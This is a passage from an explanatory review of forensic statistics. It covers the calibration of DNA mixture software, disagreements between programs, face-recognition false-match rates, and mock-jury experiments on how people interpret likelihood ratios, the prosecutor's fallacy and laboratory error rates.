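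The non-contributors were also unrelated to the people in the mixtures, which makes them easier to exclude than someone who shares many of the contributors' alleles. *A mixed DNA profile controversy revisited* (Kalafut, Pugh and colleagues, 2021) studied a harder example, a mock case from an earlier paper in which analysts could not exclude any of eight people, though only two had contributed. The researchers simulated three mixtures from the same two contributors and analysed them with STRmix. In one mixture, which had little DNA and four times as much from one contributor as from the other, the likelihood ratios supported all eight people as contributors.

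The six false inclusions disappeared when Kalafut and colleagues tested the people in pairs, assuming that one had contributed and testing whether the other had too. This assumption is reasonable when the analyst has grounds for it, such as when a swab came from the complainant's body. For a gun or a bag that many people may have handled, the two sides may not agree that any particular person contributed.

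### What calibration adds to an error count

A program can pass all of these tests and still report the wrong numbers. Suppose someone altered it to square every ratio before printing it. A ratio of 1,000 would become a million, and a ratio of 1/10 would become 1/100. No ratio would cross 1, so the counts of false inclusions and exclusions would stay the same. The program would also rank people in the same order. But a juror who relied on the reported million would overestimate the strength of the evidence a thousandfold.

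Calibration is the property that such a program would lack. Writing r for a reported ratio, the requirement is

P(program reports r | contributor) / P(program reports r | non-contributor) = r

A test set rarely contains enough identical ratios to check this directly. Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, therefore check intervals, such as all ratios between 10 and 100. Multiplying out the equation shows how many contributors should fall in an interval:

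share of contributors in the interval = sum of non-contributors' ratios in the interval / number of non-contributors tested

Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 non-contributors, and four of them get ratios between 10 and 100: 20, 20, 30 and 30. These add up to 100, which is 1 percent of 10,000, so if the ratios are accurate, 1 percent of contributors should also get ratios in that range. If only 0.1 percent do, the program overstates the evidence in that range about tenfold. An estimate based on only four ratios is imprecise, so Hannig and Iyer also calculate how far it could be off by chance.

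An older check is whether the likelihood ratios for non-contributors average one, as they should. This average depends on very rare, very large values. A single ratio of a million among a million comparisons adds one to the average, and a laboratory may not happen to observe it. Even an average of exactly one does not show that the software is calibrated, because overstated ratios in one range can offset understated ratios in another.

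Hannig and Iyer's examples show that a method can separate true links from false ones well and still be poorly calibrated. One method compares the chemistry of car paint. Given one pair of samples from the same car and one from different cars, it assigns the higher ratio to the same-car pair about 98 percent of the time. But a reported ratio of 12,000 overstates the evidence by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000, with 95 percent confidence. The test data therefore support a ratio between 0.12 and 12, and the lower end of that range favours different cars. A fingerprint program also separated true links from false ones very well, but overstated the evidence for ratios between 1/100 and 10,000. A method for comparing inks was much better calibrated.

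In *Are reported likelihood ratios well calibrated?*, Hannig, Riman and colleagues (2019) tested two DNA programs, which they call only "Software A" and "Software B", on two-person and three-person mixtures from the PROVEDIt collection. Software A appeared to overstate the evidence against the person increasingly as its likelihood ratios rose above one. Software B appeared to overstate it by a little less than a factor of 10, so a reported ratio of 1,000 would be worth slightly more than 100. Riman and colleagues later tested STRmix and EuroForMix on the same collection, but this does not establish that those programs are Software A and Software B.

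These estimates are quite uncertain. Few non-contributors get high ratios, so the researchers had to extend the observed pattern with a statistical curve. They concluded that the available data were not enough to show that large ratios are calibrated. They also pooled the two kinds of mixture, which might hide differences between them.

*Calibration of STRmix LRs following the method of Hannig et al* (Buckleton, Kruijver and colleagues, 2020) reports results from a related test that are more favourable to STRmix. The paper compares the test to checking weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about half of them. Similarly, researchers can combine each ratio with chosen prior odds to get a posterior probability that a person is a contributor, then check whether about half the people with a 50 percent probability are contributors.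 In one set of laboratory mixtures, the probabilities calculated from STRmix's ratios roughly matched the share of true contributors. Calibration can differ between collections of samples, so this result and the overstatement in the 2019 test could both be correct.

### When two programs disagree

The sharpest disagreement between STRmix and TrueAllele in a criminal case concerns the bag of methamphetamine in Sandoval. Both results favoured exclusion, but the likelihood ratio of 1/24 in the laboratory's STRmix report was about 50,000 times TrueAllele's. In a 2023 case study, the legal scholar William Thompson compared the results at each DNA location and attributed the gap to differences in the programs' models, cutoffs for peaks and estimates of each person's share of the DNA, and to a special procedure that TrueAllele used at some locations. He concluded that laboratories should validate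 the programs on samples that closely resemble the evidence.

Perlin blames STRmix's cutoff for peaks, and his own figures partly support him. At the lowest cutoff, the gap narrowed to a factor of 25, and STRmix now gave the more extreme result. That is still a large difference, and it doesn't show which ratio was better calibrated. Finding out would require a set of equally faint mixtures with known contributors, since the bag alone can't provide the answer.

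Riman and colleagues found similar gaps in such mixtures. The two programs differed by a factor of 1,000 or more in about 4 percent of the comparisons with true contributors. Most of these comparisons involved the person who had supplied the smaller share of the DNA. In one degraded mixture, that person had contributed 15 trillionths of a gram, and one of his alleles was missing from the data. EuroForMix gave a ratio of about 200 billion and STRmix about 4,000. Both programs correctly included him, but the test did not show which ratio better described the evidence.

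Some of the gaps had identifiable causes. The version of EuroForMix that the researchers used did not model one kind of stutter, so in one case it treated a false peak as a real allele. This cut the likelihood ratio for a true contributor by a factor of more than 10,000. When the researchers removed the peak, EuroForMix's ratio was within about a factor of 10 of STRmix's. A later version models this kind of stutter, so an error rate measured on one version of a program may not apply to the next.

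A thousandfold gap matters less between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ than between 10 and 10,000. Laboratories often translate ratios into phrases such as "moderate support" or "strong support". In about one in ten comparisons with true contributors, the two programs' ratios fell into different verbal categories, though usually neighbouring ones.

In other comparisons, the programs mostly agreed. In Anderson, Cybergenetics ran the same data through five programs from other developers, and Bove reports that all five gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* reports that results from another program, MaSTR, generally agreed with those from EuroForMix. However, for one person in a three-person mixture, MaSTR gave a ratio of 9,550 and EuroForMix gave 4 million. The sample contained plenty of DNA from all three people, so large disagreements are not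 limited to samples with very little DNA.

Laboratories that use the same program can also choose different settings. ISHI News' *Evaluation of Inter-laboratory Probabilistic Genotyping Parameters* describes a test in which researchers ran STRmix 6,119 times with the settings of eight laboratories and calculated about 61 million ratios. The ratios for mixtures of two, three and four people were similar whichever laboratory's settings they used. This is good evidence that ordinary differences in settings have little effect across a large set of samples, but it doesn't rule out a large effect on one difficult sample, such as the cutoffs had in Sandoval.

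If separately written programs all produce a high ratio, a coding fault in any one of them is a less likely explanation. Their agreement offers less protection against mistakes they share. If an analyst gives six programs the same wrong number of contributors, or the same contaminated sample, all six may agree on a misleading answer. Cheng (2021), in a comparison of EuroForMix and STRmix that involved people behind both programs, acknowledges that small modelling errors may add up and that the data used to set up the models may be unsuitable.

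### What scientific reviewers asked for

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the evidence for several forensic methods. It accepted probabilistic genotyping only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA and the total amount was sufficient. For more difficult samples, it wanted further tests on mixtures like those in casework, preferably by scientists with no connection to the developers.

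Thirty-one laboratories responded by pooling their internal tests of STRmix, a much larger set of results that covered 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. This extended the evidence well beyond three contributors. A lawyer would also need to know how many of these mixtures resembled the crime-scene sample, with the same number of people, a similar amount of DNA and a similarly small share from the person in question.

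In its review of DNA mixture interpretation, published in final form in December 2024, NIST asked for enough public data to let outsiders assess how reliable the methods are. Outsiders need individual results to recalculate an error rate for one kind of mixture, but a laboratory's summary may state only that its software passed. Riman and colleagues came close to meeting NIST's request. They published the likelihood ratio for every comparison and identified the mixture used, so a defence expert could pick out the faint four-person samples and count the errors.

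Their study does not cover TrueAllele, though, and DNA researchers still lack a common measure for comparing programs. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* reviewed 136 publications on automated systems that produce likelihood ratios. Many fields use a score called Cllr, but the review found that DNA studies did not. Cllr penalises a system for ratios that support the wrong conclusion, and the penalty grows with the strength of the ratio. A perfect system scores 0 and an uninformative one scores 1. Scores from different studies were hard to compare because each study used its own data, so the review called for public benchmark datasets.

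### Face-recognition tests

NIST also continually tests face-recognition software on photographs of people whose identities it knows. It measures one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photographs show the same person, separately from searches, which compare one photograph with a whole gallery. The false-match rate can be tiny in one-to-one comparisons while false matches are common in searches.

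Suppose two photographs of different people have a one in a million chance of scoring above the program's threshold, and treat the comparisons as independent. For a search of N photographs that do not include the person in question, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

The chance of at least one false match is about 1 percent with a gallery of 10,000 photographs and 63 percent with one million. With ten million, a false match is almost certain. Some programs adjust their scores for gallery size, so the increase may be smaller in practice.

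A higher threshold reduces false matches but makes the program miss more people who are in the gallery. A blurred or angled photograph tends to lower the right person's score, and an operator who lowers the threshold to find him also gets more false matches. Police searches often have no effective threshold, because the program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the person is not in the gallery, every face on that list belongs to someone else, even if the program performed well in laboratory tests.

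The rate can also depend on who is in the photographs. NIST reported in 2019 that, for many programs, false matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. To apply a laboratory rate to a particular search, a court would therefore need to know the program's version, the threshold, the gallery, the photograph's quality and the person's demographic group. Even then, the rate would not include mistakes by the officer who chose one face from the software's list.

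### From a tested group to a single case

The same difficulty arises with DNA when someone applies a group's error rate to one defendant. EuroForMix falsely included 2 percent of the non-contributors in Riman and colleagues' two-person mixtures, 32 percent in the four-person mixtures and 17 percent overall. The overall figure is accurate, but it mostly reflects how many mixtures of each kind the researchers included. For a four-person sample, 32 percent is a better guide, and a rate from four-person samples with equally little DNA would be better still. Each restriction makes the group more relevant but smaller, so chance affects its error rate more.

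Even when the test samples closely resemble the evidence, the error rate in the tests is not the chance of error in the case. STRmix falsely included 14 of the 508 non-contributors in the four-person mixtures, or one in 36. An expert could report this as the program's record on such mixtures, but telling a jury that there is a one in 36 chance that the defendant did not contribute would be the prosecutor's fallacy. It would also ignore the size of his likelihood ratio. None of the 14 had a ratio above 587, so the tests support treating a ratio in the trillions as much stronger evidence than a ratio of 5. But 508 comparisons are too few to confirm that it is trillions of times stronger.

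## Mock-jury experiments on likelihood ratios and match statistics

Researchers study how people weigh match statistics by giving volunteers a summary of an imaginary criminal case. The volunteers estimate the odds that the defendant is guilty, read the forensic evidence, and estimate the odds again. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives what Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) call the "effective likelihood ratio" in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, a review of 17 papers.

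Suppose a volunteer first thinks the defendant is twice as likely to be innocent as guilty, or odds of 0.5 in favour of guilt. After reading about a DNA match, she thinks he is three times as likely to be guilty as innocent. Her effective ratio is 3/0.5, or 6. If the expert had reported a ratio of 1,000 and she had fully accepted it as evidence of guilt, her new odds under Bayes' rule would have been 500.

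The answer format can limit the effective likelihood ratio that an experiment can measure. A volunteer who answers in whole percentages and avoids 0 and 100 can move at most from 1 percent to 99 percent. That is an effective ratio of 9,801, so she cannot show that she accepts a ratio of a million.

### The same numbers for DNA and shoeprints

For *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) recruited 541 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants read about a man accused of sexually assaulting a woman in her home. He had been near the house, but he didn't fit her first description of the attacker and had a fairly credible alibi. At this stage the forensic test was inconclusive, and 3.6 percent of participants voted guilty.

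They then had to suppose that the test had linked the man to the scene through DNA on a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on the floor. An expert described the strength of the link with a random match probability (one in 100 or one in a million), a likelihood ratio (100 or a million) or a phrase ("moderate support" or "very strong support"). Everyone also read a summary of the expert's cross-examination, in which he admitted that a coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence could incriminate an innocent man, and that his figure covered only coincidence.

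The same statistics had more influence when they described DNA than when they described a shoeprint. About 24 percent of participants who read about DNA voted guilty, compared with 10 percent of those who read about a shoeprint. It is less clear how the strength of the evidence affected verdicts. According to the paper's abstract, verdicts depended on the strength of the DNA evidence in every format. But when Thompson and Newman combined the DNA and shoeprint results and analysed each format separately, strength had a significant effect on verdicts only for random match probabilities.

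How much participants changed their estimates of guilt depended heavily on how they gave those estimates. About half chose from 17 statements, most a factor of ten apart, such as "about 999 chances in 1,000 that he is guilty". They treated the stronger evidence as if its likelihood ratio were about 100 and the weaker evidence as if it were about 10, whichever format the expert used. The other half supplied their own odds, and their median effective likelihood ratio was only 1.5.

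Thompson and Newman suspect that the list is more accurate, because it is easier to tick a box for a very high probability than to think of a very large number. Morrison and colleagues, who include Thompson, now recommend letting people state any odds they like. They suggest that participants may have picked a position on the list without much regard for the numbers beside it. Researchers could test this by keeping the 17 positions but changing the labels. If people still chose the same positions, we could learn little from the larger shifts about how they understood the evidence.

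Few people would accept a ratio of a million at face value after an expert had conceded that laboratories make mistakes, and Bayes' rule does not require them to. Thompson and Newman therefore asked each participant to estimate the chance that an innocent man would be incriminated by coincidence (c), by a laboratory error (e) or by planted evidence (f). By their formula, the match should then be worth

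1 / [f + c × (1 − f) + e × (1 − c) × (1 − f)]

If someone estimates the chance of a coincidental match at one in a million and each of the other two risks at one in 1,000, she should give a match a likelihood ratio of about 500.

Participants who used the list and read about DNA shifted about as much as their own estimates implied. For shoeprints, the shifts were on average about 30 times smaller than the estimates implied. Among people who stated odds, the median effective ratio was 1.5, while the median ratio implied by their estimates of error was 98. Thompson and Newman think that people also judge whether a kind of evidence is credible in general, and that DNA benefits from its reputation in the news and television dramas.

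However, people can be consistent with their own estimates and still rely too much on the evidence. When the expert said that one person in 100 would match the DNA, participants' estimates of the chance of a coincidental match averaged just under one in 1,000. Participants also thought a laboratory error was less likely when the expert reported stronger evidence, although the rarity of a DNA profile does not affect the chance that a technician will swap two tubes.

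### Accepting a fallacy and committing one

Participants were confident that they understood the expert, rating themselves 6 out of 7 on average. Yet nearly two-thirds accepted at least one statement expressing a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, such as "there is only one chance in one million" that the DNA came from anyone else. About half accepted a version of the defendant's fallacy, that the match had little value because many other people could have left the DNA. Their answers were strongly associated with their verdicts.

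| Fallacies accepted | Participants | Share voting guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's only | 192 | 32% |
| Defendant's only | 97 | 3% |
| Both | 152 | 5% |
| Neither | 66 | 15% |

The fallacies may not have caused the verdicts. Participants judged the statements after voting, so people who already thought the man guilty may have been more willing to accept a statement that made the evidence sound conclusive.

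The format of the testimony also appeared to affect whether people accepted the prosecutor's fallacy. About 86 percent of those who had read a likelihood ratio accepted at least one version of it, as did 78 percent of those who had read a random match probability and 26 percent of those who had read a phrase. But the false statements closely resembled the numerical testimony, so participants who had read numbers may have recognised the wording. In a 2021 experiment by Bali and others, which Morrison and colleagues also review, 84 percent of people who had read a phrase failed to reject the fallacy, so phrases may offer little protection.

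Far fewer people commit the fallacy without prompting. In a 2002 experiment, Nance and Morris gave former jurors and members of a jury pool a match statistic equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 25. Someone who mistook this for the odds of guilt would put the probability of guilt at 25/26, or about 96 percent. Only 2 percent of participants gave that answer after reading a random match probability, and 8 percent after reading a likelihood ratio. Because many people accept the fallacy when someone else states it, a lawyer who states it in closing argument may mislead jurors more than the expert's number alone would.

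Professional experience seems to help people avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, but not completely. In a 1998 study by Taroni and Aitken, criminal-justice professionals accepted the fallacy in excerpts from real trials 15 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for students of forensic science and 69 percent for students of forensic medicine.

### Weak support read as a sign of innocence

Some laboratories report phrases instead of numbers because they expect jurors to find phrases easier. A British association of forensic providers recommends the phrase "weak or limited support" for likelihood ratios between 1 and 10, and stronger phrases for higher ranges. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (2013), Martire, Kemp and colleagues tested such phrases on undergraduates and Mechanical Turk recruits.

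In Martire and colleagues' first experiment, a shoeprint expert reported either a likelihood ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000 or the corresponding phrase, "weak or limited", "moderately strong" or "very strong" support. A ratio of 4.5 should more than quadruple the odds of guilt. But more than half of the people who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution thought the suspect less likely to be guilty than before, according to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from NASW, a US association of science writers. Martire and colleagues called this the "weak evidence effect".

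According to Thompson and Newman, even large differences in the strength of the shoeprint evidence had little effect on people's odds and verdicts, whether the expert used numbers or phrases.

One possible explanation of the weak evidence effect is that when a prosecution expert offers only "weak" support, jurors may infer that he looked for something better and failed to find it. A second experiment by Martire and colleagues fits this explanation. In that experiment, "weak or limited" support for the defence did not make participants more convinced of guilt, and neither did weak support for the prosecution.

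In 2014 the same group gave 404 students and online recruits a summary of a burglary trial and compared four ways of reporting evidence. Morrison and colleagues give the share of people who treated weak incriminating evidence as a sign of innocence:

| How the expert reported weak evidence | Share who reversed it |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Phrase with the full scale of phrases and numbers | 32% |
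| Cross on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| Likelihood ratio | 13% |

Some of these people may not have been paying attention, which is a common problem in online studies. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, about 7 percent of participants thought the man was less likely to be guilty after reading the incriminating evidence, even though no expert called it weak. But inattention should affect every format, so it can't easily explain the gap between 64 and 13 percent. A laboratory that translates a low likelihood ratio into words risks leading jurors to treat evidence for one side as evidence for the other.

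### A very large ratio against a strong alibi

The opposite fear is that a huge number will lead jurors to overlook the other evidence. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020) tested this in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio affect perceivers' sensitivity...?* They suggested that people might use a large likelihood ratio as a shortcut to deciding guilt, and predicted that those who saw one would pay less attention to an alibi.

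In two experiments, with 591 and 584 participants, nearly all living in England, people read about a murder and DNA from under the victim's fingernails. Some read that comparing this DNA with a suspect's had given a likelihood ratio, which was 5,500 in the first experiment and 5.5 million in the second. The others read that an examiner was still analysing the sample. Each person also read one of six alibis. In the weakest, the suspect at first couldn't remember where he had been and later claimed to have gone for a walk. In the strongest, he had been abroad as a groomsman at a friend's wedding, and border records and time-stamped photographs confirmed it.

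Seeing a likelihood ratio raised people's ratings of guilt, but they still took the alibi into account. Ratings fell as the alibi grew stronger, and fell more steeply among people who had seen a ratio. Most of this difference came from the strongest alibi, and the two groups responded about equally to the others. Contrary to the prediction, people who saw a ratio also thought a laboratory error more likely than those who did not.

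These results count against the idea that a large number leads jurors to ignore all other evidence. They don't show what the number added, because every group that read about a DNA match was also given a number. Learning that the suspect's DNA matched may have raised the ratings of guilt, regardless of the figure.

The size of the likelihood ratio made no detectable difference, though the second ratio was a thousand times larger than the first. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people are not sensitive to the value of a likelihood ratio. Their data are weak evidence for this, partly because they compared two separate experiments and partly because participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance of guilt, and accepted either ratio as evidence of guilt, should end above 99 percent, so the two ratios should produce answers less than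 one point apart.

With the strongest alibi, the size of the likelihood ratio could matter a great deal. Suppose the wedding leaves only a one in a million chance that the suspect was the source of the DNA. A ratio of 5,500 raises this to about half a percent, while a ratio of 5.5 million raises it to about 85 percent. But if laboratory errors produce a false match in one of every 10,000 comparisons with people who were not the source, the effective ratios are only about 3,500 and 10,000, and neither raises the probability above 1 percent. A participant who suspected a laboratory error therefore had good reason to treat the two ratios much alike.

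### Under-weighting and over-reliance together

In most experiments, people change their beliefs less than the reported ratio would justify. Morrison and colleagues found that average effective ratios were closer to 1 than the reported ones in all but one of the studies that allowed a comparison. The possible exception used answer scales that the reviewers could not interpret. A reported ratio of a million often produced a median effective ratio below ten, whether the expert used a likelihood ratio, a random match probability or a phrase.

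The effective ratio also seems to change little as the reported one grows. In Nance and Morris's 2002 experiment, a reported ratio of 25 produced median effective ratios between 4.5 and 9. In their 2005 experiment, the median was 7, although the reported ratio was far larger (the review gives it as 4,000 in one place and 40,000 in another). The two experiments used different cases, so this is only a rough comparison.

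Other experiments kept the case the same and varied the likelihood ratio. Martire and colleagues' participants responded more to a ratio of 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2023), in *Diagnostic information versus likelihood ratios*, tested five ratios on 738 people. The average probabilities were about the same for ratios of 5 and 55. They were higher for 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about the same across those three.

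Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into "low" and "high", with a boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. The 0-to-100 scale does not easily explain the similar answers for 5 and 55, since Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, gives 83 percent for a ratio of 5 and 98 percent for a ratio of 55. But the reviewers chose the boundary after seeing the results, and not every result fits. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, people who stated odds gave a shoeprint no more weight at a likelihood ratio of a million than at 100.

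If jurors give nearly every large likelihood ratio the same weight, they will underweight sound figures and can over-rely on flawed ones. Suppose they treat any DNA match reported with a large ratio as if the ratio were 10. If testing shows that the correct ratio is 1,000, they give the match a hundredth of the weight it deserves. If the correct ratio is only 2, and the reported one is large because the analyst assumed the wrong number of contributors, they give the match five times too much weight. Most mock-jury experiments would miss the second error because they assume the reported ratio is correct and measure how far jurors change their beliefs against it.

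A 2013 experiment by Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson came closer to detecting it. People from a county jury pool read about a DNA profile that one person in a trillion would match. Thompson and Newman describe the participants' judgements as broadly consistent with Bayes' rule, except that participants gave the evidence too much weight when the probability of a false match through laboratory error was high. An extreme match probability can therefore mislead people when it leaves out the main risk of error.

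A rise in convictions after DNA evidence does not by itself show that jurors rely on it too much. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Scurich and John as a sign that DNA can convince people too easily. Participants read a weak case against a man with a partial alibi, then learned that his DNA matched and that one person in 200 million would match by chance. The share willing to convict rose from 3 to 27 percent, and the average probability of guilt rose from 16 to 61 percent. The change in probability corresponds to an effective likelihood ratio of about 8, which would be excessive only if false matches were more common than about one in eight.

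Averages also hide large differences between people. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, effective ratios ranged from 0.01 to 10,000 among those who stated odds. Even when the median is low, one juror may treat a match as near-proof while another on the same jury dismisses it.

A juror can under-weight the likelihood ratio and still end up too sure of guilt, because her conclusion also depends on the odds she started from. In the earlier example with 10,000 possible sources and a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability that the suspect left the trace was about 9 percent. A juror who starts from even odds and treats the ratio as worth only 10 ends at 91 percent. She gave the DNA a hundredth of its proper weight, so an experiment that measures only how far the evidence moved her would record her as cautious. It would not detect that her starting odds were far too high.

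### How far the results apply to real juries

All 17 papers in the review by Morrison and colleagues collected answers from individuals, so none shows what happens when jurors deliberate. A juror who understands the figure might correct the others, or a confident one might spread a fallacy. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, people who accepted both fallacies rarely convicted. This suggests that people who find both persuasive may side with the defence's argument, though the participants had not heard anyone challenge it.

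Nearly all the experiments presented the evidence in writing, and many recruited people online. Thompson and Newman paid participants 70 cents for a task that took most of them 20 to 30 minutes. Participants had to answer questions about the facts of the case correctly before continuing, so they were probably more attentive than an unscreened online sample. But reading a summary of a cross-examination is a poor substitute for watching a lawyer question the expert, who might make the figure seem more or less trustworthy.

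Some apparent under-weighting may be sensible. Participants in seven of the papers were asked about guilt, but a likelihood ratio for DNA usually concerns only who left it. If a juror thinks one innocent suspect in ten would have left DNA on the tap for some ordinary reason, even certainty that the DNA is the suspect's can raise her odds of guilt at most tenfold. An effective ratio of 10 would then be correct, even if the laboratory had reported a billion.

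Most of the experiments also did not explain to participants what a likelihood ratio means. In a 2025 experiment, Thompson and others showed people a video in which an expert on voice comparison reported a ratio of 30 or 3,000. Some participants also heard an explanation of how to combine a ratio with prior odds. The researchers set aside apparently correct answers from people who had started at even odds, because the prosecutor's fallacy gives the right answer in that case.

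Only 7 of the remaining 232 people who heard the explanation shifted by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it. The rates of the prosecutor's fallacy, calculated in a similar way, were 13 and 17 percent. The researchers saw no convincing benefit from the explanation. But their first worked example used even odds, which may have taught some people the fallacy, so a better explanation might help.

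In the same experiment, people who thought less of the expert and his methods gave the ratio less weight. This may be reasonable, but it makes a small shift hard to interpret, because someone who understands the number but distrusts the expert can give the same answer as someone who is confused. Researchers can learn even less about people's understanding from other kinds of questions. Bali and Martire, also in 2025, asked people how much weight they would give an expert's whole report, from 0 to 100, but a weight of 60 doesn't correspond to any likelihood ratio.

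Morrison and colleagues conclude in their review that the research does not establish the best way to present a likelihood ratio. Most of them had worked on experiments the review covers, so some of the faults they identify are in their own work. They still recommend that future studies concentrate on numbers, because a phrase such as "strong support" has no exact meaning beyond the range of ratios someone assigns to it. This reason comes from logic rather than from the experiments, although the experiments on weak evidence also favour numbers.

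The largest likelihood ratio in the reviewed experiments was 10 million, about a million times smaller than the 11.5 trillion reported in Anderson. The difference may not matter if people treat all large ratios alike, but the experiments did not test ratios as large as the one in Anderson. The reviewers also propose asking participants, after they hear the evidence, what odds they now believe and what the odds would be if they applied Bayes' rule to the expert's ratio. A participant who answers the second question correctly but gives lower odds in answer to the first has understood the figure and chosen not to rely on it fully.

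## Experiments on error rates and on machine against human sources

Jurors who doubt a huge likelihood ratio may be thinking of laboratory mistakes, so telling them how often these happen seems helpful. Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, describes tests from 1988 to 1994 in which dozens of laboratories compared DNA samples whose true sources were known to the people running the tests. In five sets of results, false match rates ranged from one in several hundred to one in several thousand. These rates are too old to describe today's laboratories, but they were far higher than many of the match probabilities experts gave juries at the time.

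### Combining one in a billion with one in 50

Suppose an expert reports a random match probability of one in a billion, and his laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 50 comparisons with people who were not the source. For someone who was not the source, the chance of a reported match is 0.000000001 from coincidence plus 0.02 from error, or 0.020000001. The likelihood ratio is the inverse, about 50, so the random match probability barely affects it.

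A juror who combined the two figures wrongly could get a very different answer. Averaging them gives a ratio of about 100, and multiplying them, as if a false match required both a coincidence and an error, gives 50 billion.

Koehler, Chia and Lindsey (1995), in *The Random Match Probability in DNA Evidence*, tested mock jurors with a match probability of one in a billion and a laboratory error rate of one in 50 or one in 1,000. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, participants who saw the match probability convicted more often whether or not they also saw an error rate, which had no effect on verdicts. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, report that people who saw only the match probability convicted twice as often as those who received the laboratory error rate or a single figure combining both risks. These accounts suggest that the error rate lowered convictions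 when it replaced "one in a billion", but not when jurors had to combine the two numbers themselves.

Schklar and Diamond (1999), in *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, tested whether people's own beliefs about laboratories also affect how they weigh DNA evidence. They gave 219 students a two-page account of a sexual assault trial and one of seven versions of the DNA testimony. Some versions put the chance of a coincidental match at one in a billion and the chance of laboratory error at 2 percent, while others reversed the two figures, which leaves the likelihood ratio at about 50.

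The students combined the figures incorrectly and gave the match less weight than Bayes' rule required. But the weight also depended on how likely they thought laboratory errors and deliberate tampering were. That makes it harder to call their caution a mistake, because a student who reads that a laboratory errs once in a billion tests has good reason not to believe that figure.

Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, found that disclosing a laboratory's error rate, where it had any effect, made people more willing to convict. They gave members of an Illinois jury pool a match probability of one in 40,000 and told some of them that the laboratory's false-positive rate was one in 1,000. Anyone who had assumed a perfect laboratory should then have cut the match's likelihood ratio from 40,000 to about 976.

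This may be reasonable if people start out suspicious. Among Thompson and Newman's participants who stated odds, the median estimates of coincidence, error and planted evidence implied a likelihood ratio of only about 98 for a match. Someone with similar doubts who learns that the laboratory errs once in 1,000 tests should trust the match more.

People seem to judge a reported match more accurately when they count people instead of combining probabilities. Suppose one of 10 million men left a trace, one man in a million shares the profile, and the laboratory falsely reports a match for one man in 100,000. A test of all 10 million would report matches for the source, about 10 men who share his profile by coincidence, and about 100 men because of laboratory error. Without other evidence, each of these roughly 111 men has less than a 1 percent chance of being the source. Kaye and colleagues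 report that in a 2003 experiment by Lindsey and others with the same two rates, people who received the expected numbers of true and false matches gave more accurate probabilities than people who did not.

Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, note that parties have rarely presented the probability of a false report to real jurors. In a 1995 Virginia case, the judge refused to hear about errors in other laboratories' tests without evidence that the state's own laboratory had made errors too.

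Koehler, who was the witness in that case, replies that a clean record can be very weak evidence of a low error rate. A laboratory with no errors in ten tests could still have an error rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. He would use the industry-wide rate until a laboratory has taken enough tests to establish its own, since not every laboratory can be better than average. His argument justifies using the industry-wide rate as a starting point, but it doesn't show that the chance of error in a particular case equals that rate.

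### Error rates for a trusted and an unfamiliar method

The effect of an error rate also depends on how reliable jurors already think the method is. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, asked 897 people recruited online to read about a shop robbery. The only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. The expert either declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio, and in some versions the judge's instructions included an error rate.

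The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with voice comparison. When fingerprint testimony included an error rate, the odds of a guilty vote were about a third of what they were when the testimony had no qualification. For example, if 60 percent of people would have convicted without the error rate, about 32 percent would convict with it. The error rate had no such effect for voice comparison, perhaps because people already expected that method to be unreliable.

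Garrett and colleagues report that the error rate also did not reduce guilty votes when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio. A ratio may already make jurors aware that the match is uncertain, so the error rate adds less. This result gives reason to doubt that error rates will correct over-reliance on DNA software, because its output is also a likelihood ratio.

Comparing how people respond to good and bad records shows more about how well they judge the evidence than a fall in guilty votes alone. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence*, made this comparison in two studies with 1,398 and 1,420 participants. The main evidence was a bite mark or a fingerprint, and the examiner had taken blind tests, which examiners do not know are tests. Some participants read that he had made no mistakes in the past year, and others read that he had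 made six. A third group read that he claimed to be highly proficient but offered no proof, and a control group read nothing about his proficiency.

In both studies, participants convicted less often when the examiner had made six mistakes than in the other conditions, though 65 percent still convicted in the first study and 71 percent in the second. A perfect record increased convictions only in the second study. The examiner's record affected participants' opinions of the examiner but not of bite-mark or fingerprint comparison in general. Crozier and colleagues warn that laboratories could gain an unfair advantage by disclosing only good scores, and call for consistent disclosure.

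### Test results compared with likelihood ratios

Some participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with five likelihood ratios received no ratio. They instead read how often fingerprint examiners had been right and wrong in 200 test comparisons, which the researchers call "diagnostic information". In the strongest version, examiners correctly declared a match for 99 of 100 matching pairs and wrongly declared one for 1 of 100 non-matching pairs. In the weaker versions, examiners were 88, 75, 63 and 50 percent accurate.

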